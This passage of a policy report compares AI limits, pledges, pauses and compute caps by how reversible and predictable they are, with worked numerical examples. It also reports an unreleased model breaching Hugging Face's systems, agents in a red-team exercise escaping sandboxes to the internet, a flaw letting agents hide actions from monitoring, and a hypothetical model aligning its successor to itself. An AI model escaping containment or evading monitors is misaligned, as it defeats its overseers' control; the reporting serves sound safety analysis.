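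Carlsmith himself, in his reply to Bostrom, supports a shorter delay than 38 years. He puts the average person's yearly risk of death at about 0.75%, because about 60 million of 8 billion people die each year, and thinks Bostrom's 2.5% is too high. On Carlsmith's figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces AI risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives future generations. He thinks each year of delay could easily achieve that reduction for at least the first few years. But he also criticises advocates of a pause who would demand near-proof of safety before ending it, since each extra year does some harm.

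So the losses from delay are a good argument against an open-ended pause and a much weaker one against a short pause.

### Waiting without learning

Quasi-option value disappears if no useful information will arrive. Even when information will arrive, quasi-option value does not always favour the more cautious choice.

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, compares two people who face the same uncertainty and the same series of choices, except that one expects to learn more before the second choice. If the first choice is yes or no, and yes settles everything that follows, then expecting to learn more makes a person less inclined to say yes. Epstein finds a similar result for a planner deciding how much farmland to pave over for highways. The more the planner expects to learn, the less land they should pave at first.

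The result does not always hold when the choice is how much of one's wealth to spend. Spending is irreversible, but a person who expects to learn more may want to spend either more or less now. Epstein found the same ambiguity in a model of a firm.

A made-up example shows why. Someone has $100 to divide between this year and next. Next year they will put whatever they saved into one of two ventures. One quadruples the money and the other returns it unchanged, but nobody yet knows which. The table shows how much the person should save under two standard assumptions about the satisfaction they get from spending an amount c.

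| Satisfaction from spending c | Saves if they must guess the better venture | Saves if they will learn which is better |
|---|---|---|
| −1/c (strongly prefers steady spending) | $44 | $33 |
| √c (cares less about steady spending) | $69 | $80 |

Knowing which venture is better guarantees a return of four to one. The first saver can therefore put less aside and still be comfortable next year, while the second saves more because each dollar saved will earn more. The prospect of better information leads the first saver to take more of the irreversible step, which is spending now.

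A funder with a fixed budget for AI safety has much the same problem. If researchers will soon know which methods work, the funder might save more money for them. Or it might spend more now, because it will need less later, once it knows which methods to fund.

Epstein's general test depends on how the benefit of a slightly larger first step varies with the decision-maker's beliefs. If the graph of this benefit against beliefs curves upward everywhere, expecting more information favours a larger first step, and if it curves downward everywhere, a smaller one. If it curves both ways, the effect depends on what kind of information is coming.

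This finding limits the preference for reversibility less than it first seems. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the preference holds more widely than economists had recognised, including when information is worth more to a decision-maker with more flexibility. The preference fails for people who, like the first saver, are very reluctant to shift spending between periods. Epstein's simplest case, which favours caution, is the closest match for a yes-or-no decision such as whether to publish a model's weights.

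The economist Charles Kolstad studied a different complication, in which both pollution and the spending to prevent it are irreversible. Suppose a government can buy a filter for a power station now or wait a year, by which time it will know whether the pollution is harmful. There is a 50% chance that it is. The filter costs 10 and has no resale value. If the pollution is harmful, a year without the filter causes permanent damage of d.

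Buying now costs 10. Waiting costs an average of 5 for the filter, which the government will buy only if the pollution is harmful, plus d/2 for the damage. The government should therefore buy now if d is more than 10 and wait if it is less. If it could resell the filter at full price, buying now would cost an average of only 5, and the government would have no reason to wait. If it could clean up the pollution for free, d would be zero and waiting would be best. The prospect of learning whether the pollution is harmful can therefore favour either buying now or waiting, depending on which irreversible loss is larger.

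A government considering an AI licensing agency must similarly weigh the risk of spending money on specialised facilities it doesn't need against the risk that dangerous models spread before it acts.

The best reply to the objection that waiting teaches nothing is to name what we would learn. Bostrom models a series of safety tests, each of which an AI fails with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 95% risk fails almost every test, so a few tests are enough to identify it. But a system with a 20% risk passes each test 80% of the time, and one with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time, so a few tests can barely distinguish them. Waiting for such tests is worthwhile if the fear is that the system is extremely dangerous. It is much less useful to a regulator who would accept a 10% risk but not a 20% risk.

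Bostrom concludes that developers should not fix the length of a pause in advance. They should launch sooner if the system keeps passing its tests and continue working if it keeps failing. He adds that this helps only if they are willing to let the results change their plans.

### Promises that are too easy to withdraw

Some measures work only because other people expect them to last. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

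The old pledge was highly reversible because Anthropic could withdraw it without anyone's permission. This helped Anthropic, which might otherwise have had to stop while less careful companies overtook it, but it was a defect for any competitor or government that had relied on the pledge. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a company can hold back voluntarily, but rivals cannot plan around a pause that may end at any time.

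The value of a firm promise is easiest to see in a race. Carlsmith imagines two countries that could each build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and perhaps only 10% if both go slowly. To compare the choices, suppose that your country values survival at 1 if it leads, 0.4 if the rival leads, and 0.7 if both have gone slowly. Suppose also that if both rush, each is equally likely to finish first.

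| Your country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| Rush | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | (0.50 + 0.16)/2 = 0.33 |

Each country does best by copying the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. With these numbers, your country should hold back only if it is more than 57% confident that the rival will too. If the rival can drop its pledge overnight and your country is therefore only 50% confident, it should rush, and the pledge has achieved nothing. Your country should hold back if a firmer pledge raises that confidence to 80%.

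Carlsmith warns that the real situation may be worse than a stag hunt, because a government that does not believe in the danger might rush ahead no matter what its rival does. In that case, no promise would help.

Rinehart points out that a regulator's option to act later creates uncertainty for companies that might have to comply. This helps explain why some large companies ask for federal legislation, since one stable law may be cheaper for them than years of lawsuits and changing state rules. A company also has less reason to invest in expensive safety equipment if it suspects the government will soon drop the requirement.

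A revocable promise can be credible, but only if breaking it would be difficult or damaging enough. Carlsmith mentions that countries could agree to build their AI data centres in places vulnerable to attack, so that breaking the agreement would put a country's own data centres at risk. Bostrom describes a milder arrangement, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors verify that the biggest AI centres are idle. A company could likewise give several months' notice before weakening a safety pledge, or need an independent body's consent.

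Each of these arrangements is meant to make the promise harder to reverse, which lowers its reversibility score. An assessor should record the lower score and count the extra deterrence or reassurance as part of the promise's expected benefit. Otherwise the ranking would put empty promises above binding ones.

### Powers that nobody uses

A decision-maker may be able to reverse a decision and still fail to do so. In the earlier example based on Gans's model, full adoption of AI was worth 0.92 if the planner could reverse it and 0.38 if not. That example assumed that the planner would always withdraw AI on discovering that it was harmful. If the planner does so only with probability u, the value of reversible adoption becomes

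0.38 + 0.54u

Waiting a year and learning the truth at no cost was worth 0.72, so a reversible rollout is better than waiting only if u is above about 63%. An assessor who gives a company full credit for its power to withdraw a model assumes that u is 100%.

Sunk costs are one reason u might be lower. A company that has spent a billion dollars on a model can't recover the money by keeping the model in service, so the expense should not affect the decision. But the managers who approved the expense may be reluctant to admit it was a mistake.

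Dependence is different because reversal can do real harm. If hospitals have built their record systems around a model, withdrawing it could harm patients. A regulator may then reasonably leave in place a flawed model that it would never have approved.

The quick reversals described earlier all restored access to a product. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, Italy unblocked ChatGPT, and the US government let Anthropic restore Fable 5. Users or a company pressed for each change. Taking a widely used product away has fewer supporters, at least until the harm is obvious. A few cases can't establish a rule, but these suggest that lifting a restriction on access may be easier than withdrawing access people already have.

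Institutions can also act too late. Winter and Bullock note that the International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would level off or decline, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year. A regulator that makes the same mistake about AI will wait too long to use its powers.

Rivals may be the most serious obstacle. A leading developer that slows down stays ahead only while its lead lasts, and Bostrom puts current leads at a few months. Even governments that controlled most of the world's AI chips could hold back progress only for a limited time. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If this continued during a pause, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half.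 Progress would probably be slower if the pause also cut research and experiments. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably hold back the most dangerous AI for a few years, but that a pause of several decades might be impossible.

Decision-makers can make themselves more likely to use a power to reverse. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency advises reviewing decisions at fixed points against criteria agreed beforehand, which makes it harder to put off a reversal indefinitely. Winter and Bullock favour rules with triggers, which go further because they take effect without a new decision. Customers can reduce their dependence by keeping a second supplier. A company that says it could withdraw a model within a day can rehearse the withdrawal by switching the model off for an hour and seeing what breaks.

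## How are the two scales combined into one order?

An assessor needs a rule to combine the reversibility and predictability scores into one ranking, for example to decide whether the export-control order on Fable 5 belongs above or below the gpt-oss release. At least four simple rules are available, and they can rank the same options differently.

### Four rules and an invented example

Suppose that the value of an option is

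value = benefit − (probability of error × loss if wrong)

An error means the option turns out to have a seriously harmful side effect. The loss from an error is the harm that remains after the decision-maker has undone as much as possible, so it tends to be larger for options that are hard to reverse. A wider range for the probability of an error means the side effects are less predictable.

The numbers below are invented. Option A could be a filter that a company can remove in a day, B a licensing rule that would take years to repeal, and C the publication of a model's weights, which nobody can undo.

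| Option | Benefit | Probability of error | Loss if wrong | Value at midpoint | Value in worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 5 | 8 | 7.5 |
| B | 20 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 45 | 6.5 | 2 |
| C | 20 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| C, with less predictable side effects | 20 | 0.05 to 0.30 | 100 | 2.5 | −10 |

The simplest rule ranks options by reversibility and uses predictability only to break ties. This gives the order A, B, C. The rule needs no estimate of benefits or probabilities, but it lets the smallest difference in reversibility outweigh any difference in predictability. The order also depends on how finely the assessor measures reversibility. With three levels, many options tie and predictability often decides between them, but with a hundred levels, ties are so rare that predictability almost never affects the order.

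A weighted score lets a high score on one scale make up for a low score on the other. Suppose the assessor scores A, B and C at 9, 5 and 0 out of 10 for reversibility, and at 6, 6 and 8 for predictability. C scores highest on predictability because its range is the narrowest. With equal weights, the averages are 7.5, 5.5 and 4, so the order is again A, B, C. But C comes first if reversibility gets less than about 18% of the weight, and a weight that low is hard to rule out.

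Ranking by expected value, using the midpoint of each range, puts C first with 10, followed by A with 8 and B with 6.5. Unlike the previous two rules, this one takes benefits into account. Ranking by expected losses alone puts A first with 2, then C with 10 and B with 13.5, so C's first place on expected value depends on its benefit being twice as large as A's.

The last rule picks the option with the best worst case, as Koh and Sanguanmoo do when they derive their speed limit. It gives the order A, C, B. It suits an assessor who doesn't trust any single probability within the range. Its weakness is that the order depends entirely on the top of the range, which a pessimist can always raise.

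A ranks above B under all four rules. C can come first, second or last.

### Why unpredictability hurts irreversible acts most

Now suppose the assessor learns that C's side effects are less well understood than they seemed, and the probability of error could be as high as 0.30. The midpoint rises from 0.10 to 0.175, so C's expected value falls to 20 − 17.5 = 2.5, moving it from first to last on that rule. Its worst case falls to 20 − 30 = −10. If its predictability score falls from 8 to 4, C is also last on the weighted score, whatever the weights. All four rules then give the order A, B, C.

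The same 0.15 increase at the top of A's range, from 0.5 to 0.65, lowers A's expected value by less than 0.4, whereas C lost 7.5. The effect on C is 20 times as large because its loss if wrong is 20 times as large. Irreversibility therefore lowers expected value most where side effects are unpredictable. A weighted score does not reflect this, because it deducts the same amount for a given drop in predictability whether the option is a removable filter or a permanent release. This is a good reason to multiply probabilities by losses instead of adding scores.

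C's expected value fell because its range widened only upwards. If the range had widened equally in both directions, from 0 to 0.20, the midpoint would still be 0.10 and the expected value still 10, although the worst case would fall to 0. Uncertainty alone does not lower expected value. But when an estimate is close to zero, the true value can't be much lower, so an assessor who admits to knowing less will usually have to raise the top of the range more than they lower the bottom. The midpoint is only a convenience, and someone who thinks 0.30 is possible but very unlikely should use their own best estimate instead.

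A practical approach is to rank the interventions by both expected value and worst case, and to claim a firm order only where both give the same order. Where they differ, the assessor can report the probability at which the order changes. C has a better expected value than A if C's probability of error is below 12%, and a better one than B if it is below 13.5%. People who disagree about C can then argue about whether the true probability is above 12%, which is easier to investigate than the proper weight for reversibility. As with quasi-option value, adding a separate penalty for irreversibility would count irreversibility twice.

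### Pilots and stages

An option's place can change completely if the decision-maker tries it out first. Suppose that the company in the example hosts its model for a trial period before it publishes the weights. The trial costs 1. If publication would be an error, the trial reveals this 80% of the time, and the company keeps the weights private. For simplicity, the trial does no harm itself and never gives a false alarm. If p is the probability of error, C is now worth

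−1 + 20(1 − 0.8p) − 100 × 0.2p = 19 − 36p

With p between 0.05 and 0.30, C's midpoint value is 12.7 and its worst case is 8.2. C moves from last place to first on both measures, even though publication is as irreversible as before. However, the trial must catch at least 46% of errors for C's midpoint value to exceed A's.

Other options may deserve a trial too. The same trial would raise B's value to 11.5 at the midpoint and 9 in the worst case, so the order of B and C would depend on the rule. The trial would be useless for A, because A is worth 10 − 5 = 5 even if it goes wrong, so the company would go ahead whatever the result.

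Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a similar choice for a company that might adopt AI for its own work. In each of two periods, the company's surplus from using AI is k × m, where k is how well the company can use AI and m is how good the available AI is. Full deployment costs 2, which the company can't get back. It has three choices:

- **Deploy now.** The company earns a surplus immediately, but the system it installs captures only part of the improvement in AI by the next period.
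- **Run a pilot.** This costs 0.12 and earns nothing yet, but it raises k from 0.8 to 1.2. The company then sees how good the new AI is and deploys it only if that is profitable.
- **Wait.** The company makes the same decision later without having learned anything.

Today's AI has a quality of 1. The table shows what each choice is worth for different expectations about the next period.

| Expected quality next period | Share of improvement captured | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
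|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 80% | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 |
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

A pilot is better than waiting exactly when it costs less than the value it is expected to add to the later decision. When the expected quality is 1.8, a pilot adds about 0.22, so it is worth running at a cost of 0.12. When the expected quality is 1.4, the same pilot is not worthwhile because it adds only about 0.02, since the company will probably not deploy AI anyway.

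Greater uncertainty about future AI raises the value of piloting and waiting, provided that the average forecast stays the same. A company that pilots first can decline to deploy if AI is disappointing, and it gains more if AI turns out to be very good. The value of deploying now doesn't change.

Faster progress can also be a reason to delay full deployment. At an expected quality of 1.8, deploying now beats a pilot if the installed system can capture more than about 48% of the improvement. At 2.4, that threshold rises to about 73%. A company can raise the share it captures by building a system whose model is easy to replace, which makes the early commitment less costly to revise.

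These results cover one company's profits and leave out harm to other people, so a pilot that is good for the company could still be bad for society. Tewari, who works at an investment firm focused on AI, chose the numbers as illustrations, and the model assumes that the company knows in advance how much a pilot will teach it. The paper also recommends stating beforehand what result would lead to full deployment and what result would end the pilot, and this recommendation does apply to public decisions. Without such conditions, an assessor has little reason to rank a staged version above an immediate commitment.

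OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company introduces its models in stages. OpenAI first trains and tests a model in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. Its employees then use the model for practical work, and finally outside customers get access. The model needs a safety review before each move. An assessor should score each stage separately, because a model gets harder to withdraw as its use spreads.

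A trial can also cause harm. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models, and it now thinks the responsible approach is to train its most advanced models without live internet access. The invented trial above assumed no harm, so its figures are too favourable for a model that might escape its test environment.

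### Weighing the two kinds of error

Someone deciding whether to allow a new technology can mistakenly block a harmless one or allow a harmful one. Advocates of the innovation principle usually emphasise the first mistake, and advocates of the precautionary principle the second. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) argues that the weak versions of the two principles are compatible, because each requires the decision-maker to take into account the losses from both mistakes.

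The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration. It holds that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The weak innovation principle requires a full assessment of how a proposed policy would affect innovation. Kaivanto combines them using signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about making decisions from unreliable evidence. If p is the probability that the technology is harmful, the decision depends on the ratio

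[(1 − p) × cost of wrongly blocking] / [p × cost of wrongly allowing]

A regulator should block the technology if the ratio is low enough, allow it if the ratio is high enough, and wait and monitor in between. The width of this middle zone depends on how well scientists can currently distinguish a harmful technology from a harmless one. If they can't distinguish them at all, the zone disappears, and the regulator should block the technology if the ratio is below 1 and allow it if the ratio is above 1.

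For option C without a trial, wrongly blocking loses the benefit of 20, and wrongly allowing causes a net loss of 100 − 20 = 80. If p is between 0.05 and 0.15, the ratio is between 4.75 and 1.4, so even a regulator with no further evidence should allow C. If p could be as high as 0.30, the ratio could be as low as 0.58, and a cautious regulator and an enthusiastic one could reach opposite decisions while agreeing about both losses. Kaivanto describes a related problem in which the public loses trust in science and regulators, so each interest group relies on its own view of the ratio and society becomes polarised.

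A regulatory sandbox is one way to use the middle zone. It is a legal arrangement, unlike OpenAI's sandboxes, which are isolated computers. A regulator lets a company test a product on a limited scale for a limited time, usually about six months, and watches the results. These limits reduce the harm if allowing the product proves to be a mistake, so the regulator doesn't have to either ban it immediately or approve it without restrictions. The UK medicines regulator launched a sandbox in 2024 for AI used as a medical device. Kaivanto thinks that sandboxes can work for particular applications of general-purpose models but not for the models themselves.

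The strong versions of the principles cannot be reconciled in this way. One version of the precautionary principle would stop an activity that risks significant harm until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. At the other extreme, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, argued in 2019 that speculative concerns should not hold back the concrete benefits of AI. Kaivanto objects that such positions rest on values that their holders refuse to trade against anything else. The rule that puts reversibility first works the same way, since it lets no gain in predictability make up for any loss of reversibility. It is a reasonable way to sort options quickly but a poor basis for a final decision.

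### Schemes already in use or proposed

The closest existing model for a ranking of AI interventions comes from climate policy. The Royal Society's *Geoengineering the climate* (2009) compares methods of geoengineering, which means deliberate, large-scale intervention in the Earth's climate to moderate global warming. It therefore ranks interventions and not harms. A working group gave each method a rating from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good) on four criteria: effectiveness, affordability, timeliness and safety. Here are three of its twelve sets of ratings:

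| Method | Effectiveness | Affordability | Timeliness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Capturing carbon dioxide from the air | 4 | 1.9 | 2 | 5 |
| Fertilising the ocean to absorb carbon dioxide | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |

The Royal Society declined to name an overall winner because it considered the criteria incommensurable, meaning they have no common unit. This caution was sensible because the winner depends on how the criteria are weighted. Adding up the ratings gives stratospheric particles 14 and air capture 12.9, but air capture comes out ahead if safety counts 1.4 times as much as each of the other criteria. Instead of ranking the methods, the working group plotted them on a chart of effectiveness against affordability, with larger symbols for faster methods and colours for safety. The chart had no large green symbol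 in the top right corner, where an ideal method would have appeared.

Reversibility has no column, although it matters a lot for stratospheric particles. A government could stop spraying at any time, but the greenhouse gases would still be in the atmosphere and the warming that the particles had masked would return. The spraying might therefore have to continue for centuries. The Royal Society recommends that nobody use such methods without a credible exit strategy. It also suggests prioritizing research on carbon removal that is "encapsulated and reversible", and warns that societies and economies can become locked into a technology. A version of this scheme for AI should include a column for reversibility and a range around each rating to show how predictable the side effects are.

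OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts AI capabilities by the harm they could cause. OpenAI gives a capability its closest attention if the risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a way in which the capability would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable.** Tests of the capability can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe.** The harm could be the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
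- **Net new.** Nobody could cause the harm in the same way, or at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People would feel the harm immediately, or there would be no feasible way to remedy it.

A risk has to meet all five criteria, so a very high score on one can't make up for failing another. The biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement categories qualified. The last criterion covers irreversible harm and also sudden harm, even if someone could repair it later.

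If OpenAI can't yet measure a potentially irreversible danger, the capability fails the requirement that a risk be measurable and goes into a second group for further research, where the safeguards are less definite. That is a reasonable way to decide which tests to run, but a ranking of interventions should treat poor predictability as a reason for more caution.

The word "irremediable" has drawn criticism too. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the new version, infers that OpenAI left out persuasion because of this criterion. It objects that persuasion could be very hard to undo, because persuaded people would not want to undo it. It accepts the general idea of leaving out harms that society can deal with after they begin.

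OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It was still rating models under the framework in November, when it released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model was rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. The rating describes what the model could do if misused. It does not show whether limited access is easier to reverse than a general release, or whether its side effects are more predictable.

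*Beyond Remediation* proposes a threshold at which governments should stop relying mainly on repairing harm and add safeguards beforehand. A harm crosses it if the harm is effectively irreversible, damages trust or credibility in many settings, and spreads faster than anyone can correct it. The paper calls a harm effectively irreversible if nobody can restore what was lost, or something that works equally well, within a period that matters for policy.

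The proposal sorts harms and then assigns a type of response to each:

| Type of harm | Response |
|---|---|
| A product causes harm that someone can repair | Ordinary remedies |
| A product causes irreversible harm that stays local | Strict liability, which makes the responsible party pay even without negligence |
| A product causes irreversible harm throughout a system | Precautionary requirements for the product's design |
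| A product works as intended but displaces workers | Economic policy to help with the transition |

An AI-generated false accusation might fall into the second row if few people see it, while misinformation that changes what a whole population believes might fall into the third. For the third row, the proposal calls for human oversight that leaves a record, uncertainty thresholds that auditors can check, interfaces that slow users down, and ways to trace where content came from.

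Schemes that sort harms can help an assessor estimate the loss from being wrong, but they cannot rank the responses to those harms. For example, two design requirements might prevent the same irreversible harm, but one can be removed with a software update while the other leads a whole industry to rebuild its products.

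## Where do limits on AI development and deployment fall?

Limits on AI get harder to undo as more people have to agree to lift them and as more businesses adapt to them. A company can change its list of approved customers in an afternoon, while governments may need years to end a treaty. Side effects get harder to predict as a limit gets broader, because a broad limit frees computing power and time that developers, customers and rivals can use as they choose.

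### Access limits and withdrawals

The limit on Astra's cyber features and the export-control order on Claude Fable 5 both kept customers away from a working model. They belong in different places in the ranking because OpenAI can relax its own limit whenever it chooses, while Anthropic had to wait 18 days for the US government to lift the order. The lasting effect of both is the work that people could not do in the meantime.

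A company that picks its own customers knows whom it excludes, so it can list the main losses beforehand. The government's order shut out far more people than it named. Officials could probably have foreseen this by asking Anthropic how it would comply.

Withdrawing a deployed model is easy to reverse while the company still has the model and the servers to run it. The side effects become more predictable with practice, as they did between OpenAI's two withdrawals of GPT-4o, but withdrawal becomes harder as dependence on a model grows.

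A model that only a company's own staff use is easier to withdraw, because no outside customer depends on it. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in August 2026, considers a company that catches its model trying to align the next model to itself instead of to humans. Slowing down would probably help, but the better response is to stop using the misaligned model until good safeguards are in place. The company can decide in advance who has the authority to order the halt.

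OpenAI now has a similar procedure for individual training runs and tests. It aims for its monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A false alarm would then interrupt one job. The monitoring is a larger burden, since it takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

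### OpenAI's two training pauses

The training pause that OpenAI announced in August 2026 was only partial. After the July breach of Hugging Face, the company first stopped running its frontier models on research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way to execute code fairly quickly, then went through the remaining work job by job. Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment stopped for two weeks. OpenAI held the largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

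OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and product work during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI has not said how much the pause cost or how much delay it caused. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing power to investigate the hack, but that expense is separate from the cost of the pause.

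Fortune (2026) reported in September that the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI had reached its highest level in mid-August since the company began tracking it. Researchers may have turned to smaller experiments while large runs were on hold. Growing use of AI agents could also explain the rise, since the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing power a day on agents. In either case, the pause did not stop OpenAI from learning how to build better models.

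The September pause covered reinforcement learning and internal use of OpenAI's frontier models. During part of the 11 days, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to its statement in The Tribune, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services, which let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, barred internet access during training and resumed on 1 October.

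The exercise also helped people outside the company. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that popular web software relies on, and could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli has since released corrected versions. Someone listing the side effects of an 11-day pause beforehand would probably not have included this benefit.

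The safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, so outsiders can't yet confirm that the fixes were sufficient.

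OpenAI could end both pauses without anyone's permission. It announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, so a competitor relying on its announcements could have gone three weeks without knowing the pause was over.

The reaction of competitors is also the side effect with the least evidence. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a 2026 theoretical paper by the economist Li Gan (not the Gans who wrote the adoption model), models labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. In the model, if one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all of them together, its rivals slow down too, but only part of the way. Their response depends on how the prize works and may not reinforce the first lab's restraint. A training pause at one company is therefore easy to reverse and fairly predictable inside that company, but much less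 predictable across the industry.

### How a short pause creates an overhang

A pause on the largest training runs leaves most of the work behind AI progress untouched. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, explains what this does to a six-month ban on training above a certain capability:

1. Chip designs improve and companies build more data centres during the ban, so a training run of any given size gets cheaper.
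2. Researchers find better algorithms, so reaching any given capability takes less computing power.
3. Developers can't use these gains to train stronger models. The gap between what they are allowed to build and what they could build is the overhang.
4. When the ban ends, the same budget buys a much more capable model. The higher return also attracts more investment.
5. Capabilities then rise faster than they would have without the ban, although they don't catch up completely.

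Whether this matters depends on where the fast stretch falls. felipecalerof is most concerned about the "critical window", the range of capabilities in which preparation achieves the most. This is similar to the crunch time described earlier.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers would otherwise be in the critical window from month 24 to month 36. If a six-month ban today simply shifted everything, they would be there from month 30 to month 42, which is still 12 months. With an overhang, they might enter in month 27 and leave in month 37. The ban would then delay the danger by one month but shorten the window, when preparation works best, by two months. A limit that halved the speed of progress throughout the window would lengthen it to 24 months.

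The loss is greater if a long or strict ban ends shortly before the window. If the window is still far off when the ban ends, developers use up the overhang before they reach that point, so the ban barely changes how long they spend in the window.

For this reason felipecalerof prefers limits that a regulator can tighten or relax, such as a cap that rises over time or a tax with a variable rate. Nobody knows exactly when the critical window begins, so nobody can time a short pause to fit it. Freezing too early also keeps people from finding out, whereas slow progress continues to produce evidence. Once researchers have learned most of what they can from one generation of models, they need somewhat stronger ones to learn more. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit can be adjusted in much the same way.

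An overhang builds up under an adjustable limit too. As the forbidden capability gets cheaper to reach, more companies and countries can reach it, and each has more to gain by breaking the rules. The regulator must eventually either let progress speed up or restrict the sources of the overhang, such as chip factories and published research, at a much higher cost. The problem might ease over several years, because weaker demand for AI chips would slow hardware improvements, but felipecalerof doubts that anyone can be confident it will.

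He still thinks a complete pause could be right in some conditions. Harm might appear without warning at a certain level of capability. Preparation might be about as useful far from the danger as close to it, or it might take so long that only a complete pause would allow enough time.

This case against short pauses is based on reasoning rather than measurement. OpenAI's August pause is consistent with the first half of the argument, since experiments continued at a record rate while the largest run was on hold. But no published evidence shows that the company's models then improved faster than they would have without the pause, and a two-week pause may be too short to show such an effect.

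### Limits on research compute

A government could limit research compute, the computing power that companies use for research, to slow the growth of an overhang. felipecalerof cites an estimate that final training runs use only about 10% of this compute, although it covers one company in one year. By that estimate, a cap on individual runs would leave the other 90% free for finding better algorithms.

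He proposes an annual cap on each company's total research compute, a progressive tax on amounts just below the cap, and a separate cap on single training runs in case companies hide part of their research. A company would get a higher cap if it had an approved safety case, which is a documented argument that its work is safe enough. He would use caps against harms that appear suddenly, such as loss of control, and taxes against harms that grow gradually.

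The choice between a cap and a tax also determines which side effect is hard to predict. A cap fixes the amount of research but may cost the industry far more than the government intended. A tax makes the cost more predictable but the amount of research less so, and it slows companies less as they become willing to pay more.

Some evasion is easy to foresee. A company might split itself into several firms or record research as service to customers. A cap that binds only the leaders would also let others catch up. felipecalerof is less sure about his other proposal, a tax on the use of the most capable models to slow job losses. If the tax is too high, customers can run open-weight models on their own machines instead.

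The AI Futures Project describes four ways for the US government to slow the most advanced AI companies. Under its plan, the government would start with the simplest and move towards those that are better but harder to carry out, using only one of the two middle options.

| Option | Example | Weakness noted by the project |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves outside customers | Companies may prepare training data for later, and their staff can still make models cheaper to run |
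| Minimum shares of compute | 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes at lower capability levels, where it is worth less |
| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier may help | Auditors have to decide what counts as AI research |
| Cap on risk | Less than a 1% existential risk per company per month | Assessors may be wrong, and a government could use their judgements to punish a company |

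Publication is meant to make the safety share enforceable. An auditor would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, but a company has little reason to do the second kind if its competitors can read the results.

The government that set these limits could lift them, and companies could resume research without building anything new because the chips would still be running. But they would not get back their lead over foreign rivals. AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. A domestic limit can therefore last about a year before the United States has to choose between speeding up and falling behind.

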